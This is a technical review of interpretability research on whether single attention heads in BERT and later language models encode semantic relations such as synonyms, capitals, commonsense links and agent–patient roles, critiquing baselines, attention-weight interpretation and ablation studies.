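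The scores for all 144 heads are the same in all four models that Serina and colleagues tested, including a multilingual one: 0.84 on synonyms and 0.91 on "belongs to". The researchers suggest that other parts of the network may store the knowledge missing from the heads. But models trained on such different text are unlikely to have learned exactly the same share of it, so the limit more likely comes from the data or the scoring.

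A different calculation in the paper is better evidence for word-association heads. It gives each head an F1 score, which penalises links to the wrong words, and adds up the scores in order of the Self Metric. For both synonyms and capitals, the total rises quickly and levels off after 20 to 25 heads, so heads with strong self-links find related pairs better than the rest. The paper doesn't report F1 scores for individual heads, so these heads could still include one for synonyms and another for capitals.

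Word position is another problem. In the capitals sentence, the city always comes five places after the country, so a rule that picked the word five places ahead would be right every time, provided BERT didn't split the names into pieces. Serina and colleagues included neither this baseline nor unrelated pairs. They could have paired Italy with Madrid or "butter" in the same sentence. A word-association head should link Italy more strongly to Rome than to "butter". A head selective for capitals should also link it more strongly to Rome than to Madrid, and should do no better than the baseline on synonyms.

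### Other sentences and a missing experiment

Serina and colleagues did vary the sentence for synonyms and antonyms, with 40 pairs and five new sentences for each relation. For synonyms, the top 20 heads found 75% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the sentence. The distance between the two words differs from sentence to sentence, so one head with a fixed offset could not have produced these results, but several heads with different offsets could have.

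The paper concludes that context has little influence on these links, but its sentences are too similar to show this. All of them use the two words to describe the same thing, and nearly all signal how the words are related, with phrases such as "to put it another way" or "quite the opposite". The paper also gives two quite different sentences containing "frigid" and "cold" but reports no measurements for them. A better test would use ordinary text that contains both words without comparing them.

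The antonym results for cased BERT are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. With the original sentence, the top 20 heads found as many pairs as all 144 (0.76). With the new sentences, the top 20 found only 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.83 for all 144. The pairs also changed, so the new sentences may not fully explain the difference. For uncased BERT, the paper gives the same ten numbers for antonyms as for synonyms, which is probably a copying error. The paper does not vary the sentence for the other five relations.

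The paper also lists an analysis of how these heads relate to BERT's performance on simple questions as a contribution, but it reports no such experiment. It therefore provides no evidence that BERT uses the heads for facts or word meanings. One test would be to disable layer 3, head 7 and see whether BERT became worse at filling the blank in "The capital of France is ___".

### Commonsense relations

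*Does BERT Solve Commonsense Task via Commonsense Knowledge?* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applies a stricter test to single heads. It uses CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions whose writers started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations, such as that a bird may be found in a cage. BERT reads the question together with one candidate answer. A head is correct if the answer, such as "cage", gives more weight to the question word that ConceptNet relates to it, such as "bird", than to any other word in the question.

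A word picked at random from the question is right 10.5% of the time. In the original BERT-base, the average head scores 12.4% and the best, 9-0 (counting from 0), scores 46.8%. After training on the questions, the average rises to 17.4%, and the best head is 8-7, which scores 49.2%.

Random choice is a weak baseline here too, because the related word is often the topic of the question. A head that favoured prominent nouns would beat random choice whatever the answer was. In the original model, a head in the first layer scores 46.2%, almost as high as the best head in any layer, and the first layer also has the highest average. Heads in that layer receive only the words and their positions as input, so much of the success requires no information about sentence structure, as we would expect if the heads relied on word association or favoured certain kinds of word.

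Cui and colleagues also examined whether BERT uses these links. For each question and head, they identified which of the five answers gave the most weight to the related word. In the last layer of the trained model, this answer matched BERT's choice 45.9% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. BERT was right on all 36 questions where this was the correct answer for all twelve heads, and on 20.9% of the 158 questions where it was the correct answer for none of them.

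However, these links cannot have caused BERT's choices. The classifier reads only the final CLS vector, and attention from the answer to the question in the last layer does not affect that vector. Cui and colleagues also removed heads one by one, and accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads whose links best matched the answers. This is not surprising, because they ranked the heads using a score that already includes each weight's estimated effect on the output. Removing a head also removes all its other links.

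On specialisation, they conclude that certain heads capture specific relations and that no head does well on all of them. Their evidence is the best head for each of 13 relations in the trained model:

| Best head | Relations, with accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 9-0 | Has subevent (55.3), part of (59.1), related to (62.2) |
| 8-1 | Capable of (47.9), desires (40.0), has a (68.9) |
| 8-7 | At location (55.9), causes (55.9) |
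| 9-7 | Motivated by goal (75.6) |
| 9-8 | Has prerequisite (54.2) |
| 9-1 | Has property (54.0) |
| 4-3 | Antonym (52.5) |
| 4-0 | Causes desire (48.9) |

Three heads score highest on more than one relation, like the head that Gangal and Hovy found was best for six event roles. Cui and colleagues don't report how each head scores on the other relations, so this doesn't test selectivity. Their overall figures suggest that at least one head, 8-7, is fairly general. It scores 55.9% on location questions, which make up about half of the 1,147 examples, and 49.2% overall, so it must be right on about 43% of the rest, four times the rate for random choice.

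Head 4-3 is a better candidate for a selective head. The average head finds only 11.0% of antonyms, which is about chance, so the ability seems to be concentrated in a few heads. Head 4-3 may also link other kinds of related words, but selective and general heads can exist in the same family of models. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies some heads in Pythia that predict opposites and others that predict any word from the same category, whether synonym or antonym.

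## Agent and patient in reversible sentences: the strongest case for semantic heads

Word association can link Italy to Rome, but it can't identify the agent in "the tiger punched the panther", because the same words in a different order describe the opposite event. Using sentences of this kind, Denning and colleagues found a head in BERT-base whose attention weights can be used to predict whether two sentences assign the same roles. The predictions were 79% accurate across twelve grammatical constructions, compared with 50% by chance. This is the best experimental evidence that a single head tracks a semantic relation, but it covers only one pair of roles, and Denning and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses the head.

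### Why ordinary text is a weak test

In most ordinary sentences, the words alone are enough to identify the agent. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed people the verb, subject and object from real English sentences, with the verb first and the two nouns in random order. People correctly identified which noun performed the action about 89% of the time. Given "chewed", "bone" and "dog", for example, a reader can tell without grammar that the dog did the chewing. A small neural network given only fixed word vectors was right 82% to 91% of the time on three collections of English text. A head or a probe could therefore find most agents in natural text without any information about sentence structure.

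People found it harder when both nouns referred to people or animals, as in "Petrarch meets Laura". Such sentences are often reversible, which means that either participant could plausibly be the agent. Reversible sentences remove plausibility as a clue, and putting each one in the active and the passive also removes word order:

| | The tiger is the agent | The panther is the agent |
|---|---|---|
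| Active | The tiger punched the panther | The panther punched the tiger |
| Passive | The panther was punched by the tiger | The tiger was punched by the panther |

A head that linked the verb to the first noun or to the grammatical subject would find the agent in the active sentences and miss it in the passive ones. A head that always linked the verb to the tiger would be right only in the first column. Each of these heads would score 50%. Natural text isn't balanced in this way, so the separation of ARG0 from ARG1 in AMR data could come from word order alone.

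### Sentence vectors follow form more than roles

The first experiment did not involve attention heads. Denning and colleagues wrote 94 active sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each:

- the same roles and structure with near-synonyms ("the attorney rescued the writer")
- the passive, with the same roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer")
- the active with the roles swapped ("the author saved the lawyer")
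- a passive with near-synonyms and the roles swapped ("the attorney was rescued by the writer")

They compared each variant with the original in four models: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, and two larger models that also predict the next word, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). For BERT they used the vector of the CLS token, and for the others the vector of the final full stop. In all four models, the original was closer to the sentence with swapped roles than to its passive. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs for similarity judged the original to be closer to its passive.

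Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these vectors more than roles do. Shared words probably contribute too. The sentence with swapped roles contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", so a method that ignored word order would produce the same result. The models also placed the original closer to the swapped sentence than to the version with near-synonyms, although that version keeps the original's structure and roles.

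### Twelve ways to give someone milk

With only actives and passives, a classifier could cheat. If the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by", the two sentences have the same meaning. For the second experiment, Denning and colleagues therefore wrote sentences about one person giving something to another, in seven active and five passive constructions. They include:

- "The man gave the woman the milk."
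- "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman."
- "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to."
- "The woman was given the milk by the man."
- "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man."

Each construction also appears with the man and the woman swapped, so each set of words gives 24 sentences, and the 50 sets give 1,200.

Denning and colleagues call the woman in these examples the patient, but in most inventories of roles she would be the recipient, and the milk, which the action affects, would be the patient. The experiment therefore tests the distinction between givers and recipients. The sentences in the first experiment have ordinary patients, but the researchers did not test heads on them.

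### The classification task

Denning and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether two sentences from the same set had the same giver. Its input was either the two sentence vectors from one layer or the attention weights from one head. For a head, each sentence supplied ten weights, covering attention in both directions between each pair of words among the two people, the verb and the object. They left out the weights between the verb and the object because these involve neither person.

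They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Each round had 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs, and half of the test pairs had the same giver, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The paper describes the classifier as linear, which is puzzling because linear classifiers are badly suited to this task. Suppose a sentence's value is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the giver is the same, and either +2 or −2 if not. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, and no cut-off puts 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. If the order of the sentences in a pair is unrelated to the roles, the classifier can get at most 75% of pairs right. The same limit applies when the two sentences' numbers are joined end to end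 instead of subtracted, as they were for the heads.

Yet the best head reached 79%, and one round with GPT-2's hidden units reached 99.5%. Either the order of the sentences gave the classifier some information, or the classifier was not strictly linear. The paper doesn't describe the order.

### Results for each model

| Model | Best layer of hidden units (%) | Heads tested | Best head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
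| BERT-base | Below 60 | 144 | 79 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 59–67 | None | – |
| Llama 2 | Just above 60 | None | – |
| Persimmon | Below 60 | None | – |

(The range for GPT-2 is a 95% confidence interval.)

The results from hidden units are weak. Many layers beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but accuracy was mostly below 60%. The accuracy of GPT-2's best layer ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out, and it was at chance or below in nearly 35% of the rounds.

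The evidence about heads comes from BERT alone. The other three models have one-directional attention, so some of the ten weights would be missing, and the missing ones would vary with the construction.

Denning and colleagues tested all 144 of BERT's heads against chance with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, a head passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. They mark the heads that passed on a colour-coded grid but give no count in the text, referring to "several" in one place and "a large number" in another.

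The correction accounts for the number of heads, but not for the overlap between the 66 rounds. Each construction is in 11 of the test sets, and every round uses the same 50 sets of words, so treating the rounds as independent makes the p-values too small, and quite a slight effect could pass. A head's accuracy is more informative than the number of heads above the threshold, and one head's accuracy stands out. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Denning and colleagues reported that this head was right 83% of the time on the constructions that people had also rated. The other 143 heads averaged 49.79%.

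### What the best head tracks

The best head is head 5 in layer 11. Its accuracy hardly depends on how much the grammar of the two sentences differs. The features in the table are whether the sentence is active or passive, whether it uses the order "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and whether it begins with a phrase like "it was the man who".

| Grammatical features that differ | BERT, layer 11, head 5 (%) | GPT-2 hidden units, layer 5 (%) |
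|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 54.2 |

Denning and colleagues also examined the head's attention weights directly. The verb attends more to the giver than to the recipient, and so does the object. The recipient attends more to the giver than the giver does to the recipient. These differences appear in most of the constructions, whatever grammatical positions the two people occupy. This comparison doesn't use a classifier, so the doubts about the 75% limit don't affect it.

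The researchers excluded the weights between the verb and the object, the milk, so the verb may still attend to the milk more than to either person. The head would then fail the single-head test for givers, although it still distinguishes them from recipients.

In reversible sentences, grammar is the only clue to the roles, so the head must depend on it. Denning and colleagues' conclusion that the head reflects roles "independent of syntax" is therefore too strong. They have shown that the head does not simply follow one grammatical position, such as the subject, or a fixed distance from the verb, since the giver may come just before the verb or several words after it.

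A fairly simple grammatical rule would still be enough to identify the giver, which in all twelve constructions is the noun after "by" if there is one, and otherwise the last noun before the verb. Every training set contained both actives and passives, so the classifier never had to apply what it had learned from one to the other. A harder test would be to train it on the seven active constructions and test it on the five passive ones.

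The head might be tracking whichever noun would be the subject if the sentence were active, rather than the agent. For verbs like "give" these are always the same noun, but in "The woman received the milk from the man", the man is the giver and the woman is the subject. If "received" gave more weight to the man, that would be good evidence that the head tracks givers, whereas if it gave more weight to the woman, the head would be closer to a very flexible subject head.

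The comparison with human performance adds little. Denning and colleagues compare the head's 79% with 70.3% for people, but the 70.3% is the share of participants who rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles, and nobody asked them to identify the giver. That share was only 56.9% in the 2024 version.

### Selectivity and use

The head therefore tracks the distinction between agent and patient, and neither word order, plausibility nor grammatical position explains the result. Denning and colleagues did not establish whether the head is selective, because they did not test it on places, instruments, capitals or synonyms. They also did not compare it with the known syntactic heads, and they leave the relationship between the two kinds of head to later work.

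Gangal and Hovy's head 8,10 was the best for both givers and beneficiaries. A head that gave both participants equally high weights could do well for each role in their test, where each participant competes with every other word in the passage. It would be useless in Denning and colleagues' test, where the only task is to identify which of two people did the giving. A head selective for agents would need to both find the participants and tell them apart.

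Aljaafari and colleagues compared semantic roles in Pythia and Llama models. They traced which heads and other components helped a model continue "The courier delivered the package to the" with "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" with "truck". The most important components overlapped little between roles, as one would expect if they were selective. However, the eight roles did not include agents or patients, and the preposition usually indicates the role, so components that respond to "to" and "with" could produce the same pattern.

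Denning and colleagues did not disable any heads and leave the question of causal influence to future work, so BERT might fill the blank in "The woman thanked the ___ for giving her the milk" equally well without head 5. Behavioural tests give some reason for caution. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* found that models could tell verbs in plausible contexts from verbs in implausible ones, but none reproduced the pattern of sensitivity that people show.

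### How a head can carry roles that sentence vectors barely reflect

One head distinguishes the roles well while the vectors for whole sentences hardly do, partly because of where the head's output goes. When "gave" attends to "man", the head adds information about the man to the vector for "gave", but not to the CLS vector. If Denning and colleagues count layers from 0, layer 11 is BERT's last, so the information never reaches CLS. If they count from 1, only one more layer can carry it there.

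BERT's original training also did little to make the CLS vector encode roles. It used that vector to predict whether one passage followed another, which a model can usually do from the topic.

Even if the roles do reach the sentence vector, they may have little effect on similarity. Suppose that the vector has three unrelated parts, with the words accounting for 80% of its squared length, the grammatical structure for 18% and the roles for 2%. Swapping the roles reverses the last part, so the cosine similarity to the original is

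0.80 + 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.96

The passive keeps the words and the roles but has a different structure. If the two structures have nothing in common, the similarity is

0.80 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.82

The sentence with the opposite meaning is much closer, as in the first experiment, even though the roles can be read from the last part of the vector.

A classifier should be able to find that part, which was the reason for the second experiment. But the comparison between heads and hidden units was uneven. For the heads, the researchers had already located the two people, the verb and the object, and the same ten weights were available for every set of words. For the hidden units, the classifier had only a single vector for the whole sentence. In that vector, the difference between "the man gave" and "the woman gave" may be quite unlike the difference between "the lawyer gave" and "the architect gave",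 and one linear rule might not cover both.

The weak results therefore don't show that BERT's hidden states lack role information. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that other tokens may contain it. Tenney and colleagues' probes, which read the vectors of the verb and the participant themselves, labelled roles very accurately, though on natural text, where plausibility helps identify the roles. Running such a probe on the twelve constructions would show whether the information is missing or just stored at the individual words.

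### Models trained from scratch

Griffiths and Musolesi studied the same question by training their own next-word models in four sizes on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then froze each model's layers and trained a probe to answer questions about roles by marking a phrase in the sentence. The table gives F1 scores. For the last column, they also froze the word vectors, except the one for the token that separates the question from the sentence.

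| Parameters in the layers | Untrained layers | Trained layers, frozen | Whole model trained on the task | Advantage over untrained layers, word vectors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 3.6 |

In the main comparison, the trained layers add 12 to 19 points, which Griffiths and Musolesi take as evidence that models learn about roles just by predicting words. In the last column, where the word vectors are fixed, the advantage is only about three points in the two larger models and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the two smaller ones. Much of the original gap evidently depends on adapting the word vectors to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that the stricter set-up limits what the smaller models can show, because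 a single trainable token must carry all the task information.

Their sentences are also natural ones, so many of the answers could come from plausibility. They argue that the frozen layers must work out who did what, because a word's starting vector is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". That is right for this pair, but Mahowald and colleagues' results suggest that few sentences in ordinary text are reversible in this way. Asking the same questions about reversible sentences would be a better test.

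In their own models, disabling the neurons that respond to agents lowered the score on agent questions by 2.9 points at the smallest size and raised it by 14.4 at the largest. These figures come from single runs, and the largest model's score before the change was under 10%, so the rise may not mean much. The results for existing models are more reliable because they come from five runs each, with randomly chosen neurons as a control. Disabling the agent neurons lowered the smaller GPT-2's score by 9.4 points and the larger one's by 0.8. In Pythia, the loss shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to roughly zero at 410 million. Disabling the neurons therefore had little effect in the larger of these models, but it did not clearly raise their scores.

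Griffiths and Musolesi interpret this to mean that role information becomes more distributed in larger models. Disabling whole layers, as they did in GPT-2, gave a similar result in their own models. The number of components accounting for 80% of the effect rose from about 2 of 4 in the smallest model to about 7 of 16 in the largest, mainly because the larger model has more components. They disabled only neurons and whole layers, so none of these results shows what a single head does.

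## What attention maps leave out, and tests that change the heads

Denning and colleagues found that one of BERT's heads gives more attention to the giver than to the recipient, but its attention map doesn't show how much information the head passes on or whether BERT's behaviour depends on it. Researchers measure the vectors that a head adds up to find out how much information it passes on, and they change heads to test the effect on the model's behaviour. Most of the recent studies use newer models that generate text, not BERT. In those models, a relation usually involves a group of heads, some of which also serve other relations.

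### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head for token *i* as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer. Wᵥ and bᵥ turn it into a value vector, and Wₒ is this head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. Token *j* contributes the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and its length, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, measures the size of the contribution.

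In this invented example, "chase" divides its attention between SEP and "cats", and the vectors have two numbers instead of 768.

| Token | Attention weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| cats | 0.2 | (3.2, 2.4) | 4.0 | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.8 |

SEP gets four times as much attention as "cats", but "cats" contributes twice as much to the output.

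Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on SEP and the length of SEP's transformed vector. The two largely cancel out, so SEP contributed little despite its large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attention to SEP works as a null operation.

Weights are less misleading for ordinary words, where the correlation was only −0.06. Within a head, the length of the transformed vector typically varies by about 22% around its average. But common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, so equal weights on "the" and "Sicily" usually mean a larger contribution from "Sicily". Attention maps therefore probably understate the contributions of content words relative to function words, and semantic relations mostly link content words. This may only modestly affect which heads are chosen,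 since in Ma and colleagues' comparison, accounting for vector lengths changed the rankings much less than switching to another family of methods did.

The null operation is a problem for single-head tests that ignore SEP. If "chase" gives 95% of its attention to SEP, 3% to "cats" and 2% to the other words, the head passes the test for direct objects, just like a head that gives "cats" 90%. But it transmits very little information about "cats".

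Vector length has its own limits. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, and length doesn't show what information a vector carries.

### Information that arrives indirectly

From the second layer onwards, a head's inputs already mix information from several words, because they are the previous layer's outputs. In "Moscow is the capital of Russia", suppose "capital" gives 50% of its attention to "Russia" in one layer, and "Moscow" gives 40% of its attention to "capital" in the next. Information about Russia can then reach "Moscow" even if no head links the two words directly. Multiplying the weights gives 20% for this route, but that ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks between the layers.

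Conversely, a large weight on "Russia" in a late layer may mainly pass on information from other words.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, with rank correlations of about 0.4 on film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but object to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text and did not show that any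 trained model would produce them. They also found that attention hardly mattered on some datasets. On one news task, F1 was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform attention. In another test, they used attention weights from a trained model to guide a simpler network that read each word without context. Its F1 for recognising diabetes in hospital records was 0.75 with those weights, 0.40 with uniform weights, and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. They conclude that attention can provide an explanation, but not the only one.

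The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions has continued for transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, maintain that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong. Whether a head tracks a relation is a separate question.

### Heads that promote a related word

A head can also attend to one word and make the model more likely to produce another. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that do this when the two words name related entities. They used InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads that predicts the next word, and 1,000 paragraphs annotated with seven relations, including "part of", "used for" and "hyponym of" (a kind of).

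They first replace each entity with a single capital letter and remove the most frequent function words. If B is annotated as being used for D, they look for later positions where the head attends most to B, giving it at least 2.2 times the weight of any other token. At those positions, they multiply a token's vector by the head's value and output matrices and convert the result into probabilities for the words in the vocabulary. They keep the probabilities of words that have already appeared in the text, subtract the average of these and set negative results to zero. The *relation index* is D's share of what remains. For example, if four earlier words have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03, 0 and 0, the average is 0.02, which leaves 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0. If D is the first word, its index is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75.

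Each of the seven relations had between 5 and 15 heads with noticeable scores. Different relations tended to share some of these heads, and some heads promoted the related entity in both directions. Ren and colleagues describe this as a "many-to-many mapping" between heads and human-defined relations, which is evidence against each relation having its own dedicated head.

There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. As printed, the formula uses the vector of the current token, not that of the entity the head attends to. Unless this is a slip in the notation, the index doesn't measure what the head passes on from B. The capital letters are also a problem, because a head that promoted all of them equally would also promote D. In a passage with five capital letters, it would score 0.2 without responding to any relation. For grammatical relations, the best heads scored close to 0.3, compared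 with less than 0.1 when the researchers replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text. For entities, a better baseline would be an unrelated letter from the same passage.

They also trained a new model and found that some heads' scores began to rise at about the time it learned to recognise patterns in examples. They infer that these heads play a crucial role in that ability, but the timing alone doesn't show this, and they didn't disable the heads to test it.

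### Reading a relation from a head's parameters

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, identify relations without giving the model any text. For each head, they calculate a table

M = E Wᵥₒ U

where E contains the input vector of every token in the vocabulary, Wᵥₒ combines the head's value and output matrices, and U converts a vector into a score for every possible next token. The entry for France and Paris estimates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France".

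For the relation between countries and capitals, a head's score is the percentage of countries whose capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row (the 25 highest for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing heads with random ones. They tested 20 relations in six models that generate text.

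They then checked the scores against the heads' outputs for prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals, 0.86 for antonyms and 0.69 for synonyms.

To test whether the models use these heads, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero cumulatively, up to 150 heads in most models. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy in percent. The control tasks test other relations.

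| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, relation heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Object to category | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90 | 87 |
| Noun to pronoun | 88 | 46 | 86 | 90 | 88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |

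The capitals result is strong evidence that Pythia needs this group of heads to name capitals but not to do the control tasks. It is weaker evidence that the heads are selective, because the researchers chose control tasks that shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads. Removing the heads might well have damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about countries, such as their languages, if those relations share more heads with the capitals relation.

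Many heads serve several relations. The 20 relations fall into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple operations such as copying. Of the heads that implement at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl span more than one category, compared with 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. These figures understate the overlap because they leave out heads that implement several relations within one category, such as capitals and languages. Many heads also implemented the same relation to different degrees, with no sharp divide between a few heads that supply capitals and the rest.

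The method doesn't use the queries and keys, so it shows what a head would pass on but not where it attends. It also works only for relations between fixed pairs of tokens, so it could not identify a head for agents, since the agent varies with the sentence.

### Removing many heads

The first large experiments on removing heads date from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, the GLUE task about whether one sentence implies another. They set the outputs of individual heads to zero and found that most heads made little difference. They also kept only the best head in a layer, one layer at a time. Accuracy always changed by less than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

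Removing heads from all layers together had a larger effect. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much small changes in the size of each head's output affected the model's error, then removed the least important first. They could remove about 40% of BERT's heads (58 of 144) without a noticeable drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply after that.

Disabling either of the two frame heads did no harm, but the same is true of most of BERT's heads, so this is weak evidence that those two in particular are useless. The sharp drop after 40% suggests that heads can compensate for one another only up to a point.

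*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, from the same year, is more informative about which heads matter. It pruned heads from the part of an English–Russian translation model that reads the English sentence. Each of the 48 heads there was given a gate that could switch it off, and training continued with a penalty for every open gate. With ten heads left, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

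*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* also found that the last heads to be pruned were those that attend to neighbouring or grammatically related words. Some of the remaining heads had more than one function, such as linking subjects to verbs and verbs to objects. These heads were still being trained during pruning, so they could take over functions from the pruned ones. BERT's heads were not trained during pruning in the other experiment, which may partly explain why BERT could spare only 40% of its heads while this model could spare 79%. The researchers also looked only for heads that follow position, grammar or rare words, so the result shows nothing about agents or capitals.

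In theory, the number of heads a model needs could depend on how many features it has to detect. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that, in a simplified model, pruning could remove all but about one head per hidden feature. Heads specialised most clearly with modified versions of the softmax, which reduce the attention of heads that have nothing relevant to attend to.

### Heads that help with ambiguous words

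A more direct test is to remove heads that seem to handle one kind of meaning. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help interpret words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They studied two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, at many points during training.

They measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the ambiguous word in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. By the end of training, the smaller model's distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings and the larger model's explained 52%. They then looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to "marinated" rose during training at the same time as this percentage.

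Two heads in layer 3 of the smaller model fitted the pattern. In one, the noun's attention to the modifier averaged 76%. But when the sentence changed to "friendly sort of lamb", "lamb" attended mainly to "of", so this head seems to attend mostly to the previous word. In the other head, "lamb" still attended to "friendly". Neither head worked reliably when a verb distinguished the meanings, as in "He swung the bat". Some heads in the larger model passed both tests.

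Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads' learned attention by setting their query and key matrices to zero. In the smaller model, this lowered the explained variation by about three percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. The head that mostly attends to the previous word contributed to the effect, especially late in training. A head that tracks something as simple as position can therefore help a model interpret meaning.

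In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads had an extra effect of only about 0.1 percentage points on average across layers, and none in the layer that best matched human ratings. Disabling the heads with the most convincing attention patterns therefore had the least effect. The larger model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the smaller one, so its other heads may have supplied the same information. The researchers did not test whether the heads are selective for ambiguous words. If the heads also link "pork" to "marinated", they may just connect nouns with their modifiers.

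### Heads for countries

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) selected heads by their outputs rather than their attention maps. The method approximates a head's outputs using the vectors that the model uses to produce particular words. To find heads for countries, the researchers used only the vectors for country names and ranked the heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those vectors could reproduce.

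They tested the ranking on general-knowledge questions with Mistral-7B, a model that generates text. Reversing the sign of the outputs of the top eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered its score on questions whose answer was a country. The score on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. When they chose heads with a simpler method, scores on both kinds of question fell equally, so the larger effect on country questions depended on how they chose the heads.

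Reversing a head's output is a more drastic change than disabling it, because the reversed head pushes the model away from the answer it normally supports. The experiment therefore shows that the heads can influence answers about countries, but it may exaggerate how much the model depends on them.

"Country" is also a type of answer, not a relation. "Where was this painter born?" and "Which country has Rome as its capital?" involve different relations, but a head that promotes country names would help with both. In a related model that handles images, Basile and colleagues found that two digit-recognition tasks shared many of their top heads, as did two tasks about satellite images. This again suggests that heads specialise in subject matter, and one subject may involve several relations.

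### Strong attention with no effect

The clearest evidence that a head can track a relation without the model using it comes from translation. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, examined four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the tests involve pronouns whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. English "it", for example, can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. A model passes if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong pronoun.

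Maka and colleagues changed how much attention a head gives to a chosen word. For example, if a pronoun gives 0.2 of its attention to the noun it refers to and 0.6 and 0.2 to two other words, raising the noun's weight to 0.5 shrinks the other two in proportion, to 0.375 and 0.125. In their terms, a head attends to a relation if the original weight is high. The relation is necessary if accuracy drops when the weight is lowered to 0.01, and beneficial if accuracy rises when the weight is raised to 0.99.

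In EuroLLM 1.7B, head 14-9 strongly links the position just before the translated pronoun with the corresponding position in the English sentence. Head 24-9 attends strongly to a relevant earlier word in tests involving auxiliary verbs. The researchers varied the weights in both heads from 0.01 to 0.99. Accuracy didn't change by more than the margin of error in either case, so the model apparently doesn't need either link. They suspect that other heads provide the same information.

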